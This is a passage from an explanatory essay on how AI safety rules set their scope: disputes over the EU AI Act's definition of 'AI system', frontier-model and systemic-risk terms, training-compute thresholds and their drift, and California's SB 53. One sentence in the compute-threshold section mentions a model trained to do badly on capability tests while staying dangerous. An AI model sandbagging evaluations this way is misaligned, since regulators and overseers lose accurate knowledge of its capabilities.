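# Proportionality as a substitute for definitions in AI safety rules

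## Why AI safety rules scale duties instead of defining their subject

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and company policies meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Each rule needs a scope that describes the systems and developers it applies to. In most fields, legislators write the scope by defining what they want to regulate, but they have struggled to do this for AI. "AI" has no settled definition, and neither do two newer terms that recent legislation relies on. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, at or near the highest level of capability. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

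Legislators have mostly responded by leaving the category broad and varying the duties within it, from few or none for harmless systems to heavy ones for dangerous systems. This approach is based on the legal principle of proportionality, which EU law defines in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union: the Union may not go further than its objectives require. The United States and more than two dozen other governments endorsed a looser political version, that burdens should match risks, in the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

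### What counts as an "AI system"

AI was already hard to define before the current laws. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed experts and read published policy documents. They found that AI researchers preferred to define AI by its technical function, while policy-makers compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. A functional definition covers a lot of software that people already use, whereas one based on likeness to humans mostly fits hypothetical future machines.

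The drafters of the AI Act chose a functional definition. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this wording into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software runs on machines. A program has enough autonomy if it turns typed-in data into an output that nobody specified exactly. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says "may". The definition therefore relies on inference to distinguish AI from other software.

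Logistic regression shows that inference is a poor test of what counts as AI. Banks have used this statistical method for decades to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. Given records of past borrowers, it finds a weight for each feature, such as income or payment history, and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The weights come from data, which is how most people would describe machine learning. Yet the Commission excluded linear and logistic regression from the definition, at least when they speed up or approximate traditional optimisation, reasoning that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". According to the guidelines, many years of use could indicate that a system falls into this category. The Commission also excluded any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as a forecast that uses last week's average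 temperature as tomorrow's.

A method's age and the quality of its results are strange grounds for deciding whether it is AI, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Council also argued from the text of the Act. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats learning, reasoning or modelling as enough to go beyond basic data processing, and regression is a form of modelling. The Council read the exclusion as limited to optimisation problems, so a regression that decides who receives public benefits would still be AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written for companies that have to comply, also found no obvious logic in the Commission's examples.

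Much of the pressure came from credit scoring, which the Act lists among its high-risk uses. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that Commission departments had delayed the guidelines because they could not agree on whether the law covered logistic regression. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says it helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading.

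In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper on behalf of around 2,500 companies, warned of signs that the EU's AI Office might count common statistical methods as AI again. The Committee wants stand-alone regression excluded because its structure is fixed and anyone can trace its results. It accepts that a regression may belong to an AI system when other components keep retraining it or generating its inputs, so the same equation could be part of an AI system at one bank but not at another. The Commission admits in its non-binding guidelines that no exhaustive list of what is in or out is possible. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

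### "Frontier model" and "systemic risk"

"Frontier model" is a difficult term because the models it covers keep changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, described frontier models as the most capable foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Because this description ranks models against each other, a model can stop being a frontier model without anyone altering it.

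A law that imposed duties on whoever was ahead would be hard to obey, so California, New York and Illinois identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Their threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Michelle Lopes Maldonado objected in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026) that this number does not track ability for long, because training becomes more efficient and developers can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Two models with identical capabilities may then face different rules.

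"Systemic risk" is even further from anything an inspector could observe. The Act ties it to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by reference to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. So "systemic risk", like "frontier model", depends on which models are currently the most advanced. The EU's code of practice narrows the risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can learn from that list which dangers to consider, but not how likely any of them is with a particular model.

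Even if the technology stopped changing, definitions would have two problems. First, danger depends on how a system is used, which a definition of the system mostly leaves out. Regression that allocates satellite bandwidth is mathematically the same as regression that ranks welfare applicants. Second, legislators care about the chance of serious harm, which cannot be determined from the model alone. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and learn its effects on the public only after release. Better evidence comes later, which is too late for some duties. For example, a developer cannot follow a rule on handling training data if it discovers only at deployment that the rule applied.

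### Broad category, narrow duties

The AI Act is the clearest example of this substitution, because the European Commission explained it at the end of the same guidelines. The vast majority of systems, even those that meet the definition of AI, will face no requirements under the Act. Its obligations apply to prohibited practices, high-risk systems, and a few types of system that are subject to transparency requirements, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

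Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, concluded that the risk tiers in the Commission's 2021 draft serve mainly to keep the legislation proportionate. In his account, the drafters had defined AI so broadly that uniform duties would have hampered useful and harmless products, and the tiers kept the law from applying to everything its definition covered. He considered this their main purpose even though the draft uses the word "risk" 344 times and the tiers resemble risk management, in which the legislator identifies, analyses and treats each risk.

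The Commission's later statement about the vast majority of systems fits his reading well. It also suggests a modest standard for judging the tiers. If the tiers are meant to exempt harmless cases that an over-broad definition covers, they can do so without measuring risk accurately, and a plain list of high-risk uses may be good enough.

*EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, by lawyers at Linklaters, suggests that the definition may not matter much, since the Act is "inch wide; mile deep" and its main duties fall on narrow categories. This seems right for most software but wrong for credit scoring. When a use is already high-risk, whether the software counts as an AI system determines whether it carries a full set of duties or none. Banks have some time before this affects them, because under amendments that the European Parliament adopted in 2026, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start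 on 2 December 2027.

### Two proposals to do without the word "AI"

If the tiers largely determine which duties apply, legislators might drop the term "AI". *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) makes the case in detail, and a later version covers the Commission's 2021 draft. The paper draws six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. Two of them concern over-inclusion, which means covering cases that don't pose the danger, and under-inclusion, which means missing cases that do. Suppose a town wants to keep dangerous dogs out of a playground and bans all dogs over 30 kilograms. The ban is over-inclusive because it shuts out a placid Newfoundland, and under-inclusive because it lets in a terrier that bites. Lowering the limit to 20 kilograms would stop a few more biters but shut out many more placid dogs.

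Schuett then assessed existing definitions of AI against the six requirements, along with three narrower ways of describing a system: how its makers built it, what people use it for, and what it can do. His verdicts follow.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids over-inclusion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids under-inclusion | No | No | No | No |
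| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible as technology changes | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

He recommended that legislators start from the risks they want to reduce and combine the narrower descriptions. For example, a law could cover police use of facial recognition (an application) that relies on supervised learning (a technical approach). He thought the 2021 draft already worked roughly this way, because its lists of techniques and high-risk uses supplied the substance and the term "AI" was an "empty shell". Legislators later replaced the list of techniques in the definition with the word "infers", which gave the term some content but also led to the dispute over regression.

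None of the four columns avoids under-inclusion, so Schuett's proposal reduces the definitional problem but does not solve it. His favorable rating of capability also depends on his examples. Whether a machine can physically move things is a yes-or-no question, but whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon is a matter of degree, and evaluators disagree about how to test it. Schuett doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, and suggested looking for more specific abilities that might lead to it, such as repeated self-improvement.

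Raimond Dufour and three co-authors took the opposite approach in *AI or More*, another response to the 2021 draft, published on Oxford Law Blogs. They observed that the draft's definition was wide enough to include calculators and decision trees. They proposed deleting "AI" instead of narrowing its definition, so that the regulation would apply to all digital technology and the risk tiers would determine each system's duties. This would have replaced the definition with proportionality entirely and made the argument about regression unnecessary, because a scoring system would have carried the same duties whatever mathematics it used.

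But their post also gives a reason to be cautious about very broad categories. The Commission based its draft on a power that the EU shares with its member states, and once the EU has legislated, member states may regulate only what lies outside the EU law's scope. A very broad category can therefore block national rules even for systems on which the EU law imposes no duties.

### Who pays to give the law its content

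In response to the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time, Schuett argued that leaving the definition to judges only passes the problem to a different actor. That is true, but it matters which actor decides, and legal economists have studied this as the choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

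The timing decides who bears the cost. A rule is usually more expensive to create, because somebody has to investigate which speed is safe. A standard is cheap to write and expensive to live under, since every driver has to guess what "reasonable" means and every judge has to work it out again. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s per use, with R greater than S and s greater than r. Over n uses the rule is cheaper overall when

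n × (s − r) > R − S.

Rules therefore suit questions that come up often and in much the same form. Credit scoring by regression fits this description, since thousands of firms use it and the method has barely changed in decades. The German banks are in effect asking for a rule. Frontier models are nearly the opposite case, because only a few companies build them and the technology changes so fast that legislators may have to incur R again every year or two. On cost alone, a standard looks better for frontier models.

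Kaplow's other main point supports the opposite conclusion. People are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it demands. A standard whose content is settled only after the event gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to release a model, and does little to protect the public if the event is a catastrophe. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing guidance in advance, though guidance does not always turn a standard into a rule. Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. The Commission's guidelines on "AI system" show why the distinction matters, since they run to twelve pages and still leave each case for someone to judge later.

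### What a threshold can measure

The simplest kind of rule is a numerical threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as comparing some quantity with a fixed value and applying more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American banking law does this for banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and the EU's Digital Services Act does the same for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both thresholds are arbitrary at the margin, since most risks rise continuously and a threshold has to be set somewhere.

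The deeper compromise is in the choice of quantity, because legislators want to pick out whatever deserves scrutiny but can only write rules around what somebody can measure. The town uses a dog's weight because it has no way to measure temper. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of quantity: properties of the developer, such as headcount or revenue; the resources used to build the model, including compute; the model's own test results; and its impact, such as the number of commercial users. They advise starting with the quantity closest to the law's purpose, then asking when it can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because a rule may achieve little if each company alone decides whether it applies, as an earlier AI policy in New York suggests.

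These considerations conflict. Test results and impact are the most closely tied to the danger, but they are available late, and people dispute how to measure them. Compute is known early and outsiders can sometimes verify it, but it doesn't measure how widely people use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy first filter. They were even more skeptical of generic measures of company size, which can miss a small developer of a powerful model and include a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the metric and its value.

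### From defining "AI" to defining "risk"

An obvious objection is that a legislator who scales duties to risk must define risk, and so may only have moved the definition from one word to another. Schuett's remark about judges applies here too, because moving the problem does not solve it. The AI Act needs a list of high-risk uses, and its term "systemic risk" depends on a ranking of models. When the German banks call regression a low-risk method, they assert what a risk-based law is supposed to determine.

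Scaling duties to risk has two advantages over defining "AI". Legislators can break risk down into particular uses or disasters and debate each separately, but they can't divide "AI" this way. And if duties rise gradually with risk, a small mistake about risk produces only a small mistake in the duty, whereas a mistake in a definition either has no effect or wrongly imposes or removes the whole duty. But many duties in force rise in steps, so a small mistake about risk near a threshold can still add or remove a whole set of duties.

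How much weight the objection carries depends on the device that lawmakers or companies use to do the scaling. There are three main ones:

- A *compute threshold* is a fixed amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. Legislators sometimes pair it with a test of company size, as California does by reserving its strictest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.
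- A *capability trigger* is a described ability that brings extra duties once a model has it or may have it.
- A *proportionality clause* requires measures to match the risk, or the size of the organisation, without fixing any line.

A compute threshold relies on a count, a capability trigger on a test, and a proportionality clause on a judgement. They differ in predictability, room for evasion and discretion. Predictability is how well a developer can tell in advance what it will owe. Room for evasion is how easily a developer can escape the duty, either by lawfully arranging its affairs so that the rule does not apply (strictly called avoidance) or by hiding the facts that make it apply. Discretion is how much the outcome depends on the judgement of a regulator or of the company itself. In principle, a compute threshold should be predictable and leave little to discretion but be easy to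 avoid, while a proportionality clause should be hard to escape but also hard to plan for. A capability trigger could fall almost anywhere between them, depending on who runs the tests. It is still unclear whether any of the three lets a developer and a regulator settle what the developer owes before they agree on how dangerous its model is.

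## How training compute is counted and used as a threshold

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer and a regulator arrive at roughly the same total for the same model. For most language models, they can estimate that total from the model's size and the amount of training text.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training it then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore about

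C = 6ND.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but well under half of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. EU law therefore presumes that the model has the "high-impact capabilities" it associates with systemic risk, while California law doesn't classify it as a frontier model.

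The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number in use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for dense models and also allow a count based on hardware, in which a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. In one of the guidelines' examples, training an unnamed model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

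The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers may have to make their estimate before training ends. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have followed the guidelines. This margin makes no difference to Llama 3.1 405B, but it matters for a model planned to fall just under the threshold.

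### Which operations belong to training

It is hard to decide which parts of a model's development to include in a count of its training compute. The longest stage is usually pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then improve it by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. They may also use some synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that there is no agreed standard for the count and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

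California's SB 53 goes further. It counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The AI Act is broader still, because its Recital 111 also lists synthetic data. The Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission also lists exceptions, some of them large.

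| Compute spent on | Included under the AI Act, according to the Commission? | Included under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No | Not mentioned |
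| Safety tests and exploratory research | No | Not mentioned |

The choice of what to count as training compute can decide whether a law applies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and a quarter as much to generate private synthetic data. The total exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the synthetic data is counted, which brings it to about 1.1 × 10^25.

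Lawmakers also need a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that in the EU, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same purpose.

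### Where the thresholds came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold. Companies had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and report how they protected the models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and set 10^26 as the threshold until then. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the same number in SB 1047, and they used it again in SB 53.

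The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, which its preamble calls an "initial threshold". Neither the order nor the Act explains why danger would begin at the threshold it sets.

Both thresholds are easier to understand when compared with the models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The EU threshold is just below these figures and the US threshold is just above them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the EU as wanting to cover the most capable models that already existed and the US as waiting for the next generation. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP.

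This technical basis is thin because it rests on a guess about which generation of models deserves attention, without any measurement of harm at a given level of compute. The executive order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences had an even weaker basis. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether any compute threshold made sense for these models, because researchers had barely studied how they improve with compute and data quality seemed to matter more.

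The Commission did publish its reasoning for a lower threshold, which helps to identify general-purpose models, a broader group whose providers have basic duties such as documentation. The indicator is 10^23 FLOP of training compute, plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general-purpose, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of around that size and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had used the least compute because its developer had trained it on far less text than some of the others.

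The Commission still relied heavily on judgement. It changed the threshold after a public consultation because it decided that several smaller models in its original sample, which came from academics and non-profits, were unrepresentative. It also treats the threshold as a guide that evidence can override in either direction. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

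### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the most thorough argument for using compute even though the numbers are so rough. They start from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used in pre-training and a model's prediction error. More compute tends to reduce the error, a model with lower error tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails. They admit that every step in this argument is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

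Their other arguments are practical. Companies can estimate compute before training, so a law can require them to secure a model against theft while they are still training it. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's code or data.

Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. They also consider compute hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. A developer can, however, train a model to do badly on a capability test while it remains dangerous in other areas.

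They conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter", a view Bommasani and colleagues later shared. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer should be able to drop precautions it took at the start. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since a small model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one.

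The computer scientist Sara Hooker had already objected that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument. Heim and Koessler replied that she had given too little weight to the limited role thresholds should play. Their reply is fair but incomplete. A threshold can still work as a filter when many harmless models fall above it, because each one only requires some testing. Dangerous models below it are a much bigger problem, because nobody will be required to examine them.

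### How many models cross the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

The list also shows that outsiders often can't check training compute without the developer's help. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. When developers published too little, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, although the true total of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. Heim and Koessler had in mind regulators with access to a cloud provider's records, who would be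 better placed than Epoch AI. A regulator without such access would have to trust the company's own figure or make a similar estimate.

The number of models above each compute threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80 models, depending mostly on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leader. These totals leave out variants, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models.

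*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by estimating the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. It gives a 90% range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

A training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already routine for a large company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. Each of those runs would exceed the threshold.

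The claim that thresholds spare small developers weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost around half as much in 2026. To address this, they suggest that lawmakers could tie the threshold to the largest existing model, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that model's training compute. With Grok-3 as the largest model, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it.

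### The efficiency drift

Raising the line keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it makes another problem worse. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

C₀ / g^t

after t years. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. The ability that 10^26 FLOP buys now will then cost 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A model that only just triggers California's law would by then have an equally capable successor almost ten times below the line, and after a few more weeks the successor would be below the EU's line too.

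Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold a year, somewhat slower than a threefold gain. The slower rate changes the two-year figure to 1.6 × 10^25 and delays crossing the EU threshold by about five months.

Lawmakers would have to lower a threshold at this pace to keep it tied to the same level of ability, but raise it as the largest training runs grow to keep it tied to the same few leading developers, so a single fixed threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, and assuming threefold annual efficiency gains, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would after two years have to be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to track ability and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP to track the leading developers,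 a 144-fold difference.

Heim and Koessler think a threshold should fall no faster than training efficiency improves, because the same ability may become less dangerous as society adapts. For example, defenders might use AI to repair software faster than attackers can break into it. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, so that a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the compute. They advise regulators against using it for now, because experts disagree about which measure of performance to use and because checking the adjustment could expose a company's trade secrets.

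How much the drift matters depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to examine the first model with some new and dangerous ability, it does little harm that developers can match that ability with less compute than the threshold two years later, because the government has already been warned. But a fixed threshold will miss those later models, so it fails if lawmakers want every model with that ability to carry the same duties. The gap can also be much shorter than two years. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

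### Reasoning training

The drift is gradual, but a more serious problem began in late 2024, when developers learned to get large gains from a small amount of extra training. They did this with reasoning training, in which a model practises hard tasks, usually with reinforcement learning, and learns to work through many intermediate steps before answering.

Epoch AI described the effect in a joint post with policy writers from Google DeepMind, whose models the thresholds cover. The post compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute for the extra training, so the total number of operations counted toward a threshold would barely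 rise. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of additional pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

Training compute also became a less reliable way to rank models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks despite a smaller final training run. The article estimates, very roughly, that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. That reduction came almost at once and is about what two years of threefold annual efficiency gains would produce.

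Heim and Koessler had expected any growth in the share of compute used after pre-training to be slow. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later stages usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. By early 2025, DeepSeek was using about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pre-training its base model. SB 53 and the AI Act rightly count this later compute. That corrects the total, but both laws give every FLOP equal weight, even though a FLOP of reasoning training can add far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training.

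Epoch AI also gave a reason to think the disruption might be temporary. Developers could multiply the compute for reasoning training quickly only because they had started from so little. Once reasoning training makes up a large share of the compute budget, further gains require a larger total, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is the general pattern, compute will again identify the leading models reasonably well, though a given amount will correspond to a more capable model than it did in 2023.

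### Compute spent at the time of use

Even a perfect count of training compute would leave out the compute used for inference, which means running the trained model. A user can often get better results by paying for more inference. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, while the model's training compute stays the same. Repeated attempts help whenever someone can recognise a correct solution, as a hacker can when a break-in works.

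Inference takes about 2N operations per token, so Llama 3.1 405B will have used as much compute in operation as in training once it has processed about 47 trillion tokens, three times the length of its training text. Ansari compared the EU threshold with the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. He suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when it can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. These numbers are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the EU and US thresholds.

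Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which makes a model much better at programming by giving it outside tools, without further training. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents, which use tools in this way, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Legislators could try to count inference compute as well, but compute is attractive as a threshold largely because a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before starting it. The developer can't know in advance how long customers will run the model on a task or what tools they will connect to it, and with an open-weight model it may never find out.

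### What defenders of thresholds answer

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared soon after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, concedes that compute is a poor measure of risk and asks what critics would use instead. If a law relied only on dangerous capabilities, someone would have to test every new model for them. Large companies could afford this but many start-ups could not, and most of the tests would be wasted on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

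This is a strong argument for having some filter, but a weaker one for the present filter, because it assumes that the most dangerous new abilities will appear first in the models with the most training compute. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to come from the biggest spenders, and values compute because it is known in advance and comparable between companies. But it warns that if the operations that laws count account for less and less of a model's ability, thresholds may eventually fail even to identify which models are at the frontier.

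The evidence from mid-2025 supports both sides. Epoch AI judged that o1 and its successor o3 had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold seems to have covered the first leading reasoning models. It also judged that the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the threshold. This split is roughly what one would expect from Heim and Koessler's argument.

Transformer also suggested two ways to adapt compute thresholds to models like o1. Lawmakers could count the compute used in reinforcement learning or inference, or they could follow some versions of SB 1047 and also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The article calls the similarity clause "a bit of a fudge" but a necessary one. The clause would cover small reasoning models that match the capabilities of models above the threshold. But a developer below the threshold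 would have to test its model to find out whether the clause applied, and one of the main reasons for counting compute was to spare small developers those tests.

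## Which models and developers the US state laws reach

California's SB 53 adds a company-size criterion to the compute threshold, which exempts small developers without requiring them to run any tests. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definitions.

### The two steps in SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

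| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about following its own framework |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
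| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The first step requires little of developers. The basic transparency report covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, most of which a company would publish anyway. The duty to report incidents is more substantial. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

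The main duty at the second step is to write the framework, which must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. The developer sets these standards itself and the law then requires it to follow them, so two large developers can have quite different obligations. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

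The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill so that it would not over-burden smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million, which the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

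Even for a large frontier developer, the framework, transparency reports and incident reports cover only its frontier models, meaning those that themselves exceed 10^26 FLOP. The law "encourages" but does not require developers to report incidents involving other models. A huge company could therefore sell mostly models that these duties do not cover.

### How the other bills compare

| Bill | Which models | Which developers owe the full set of duties | Status |
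| --- | --- | --- | --- |
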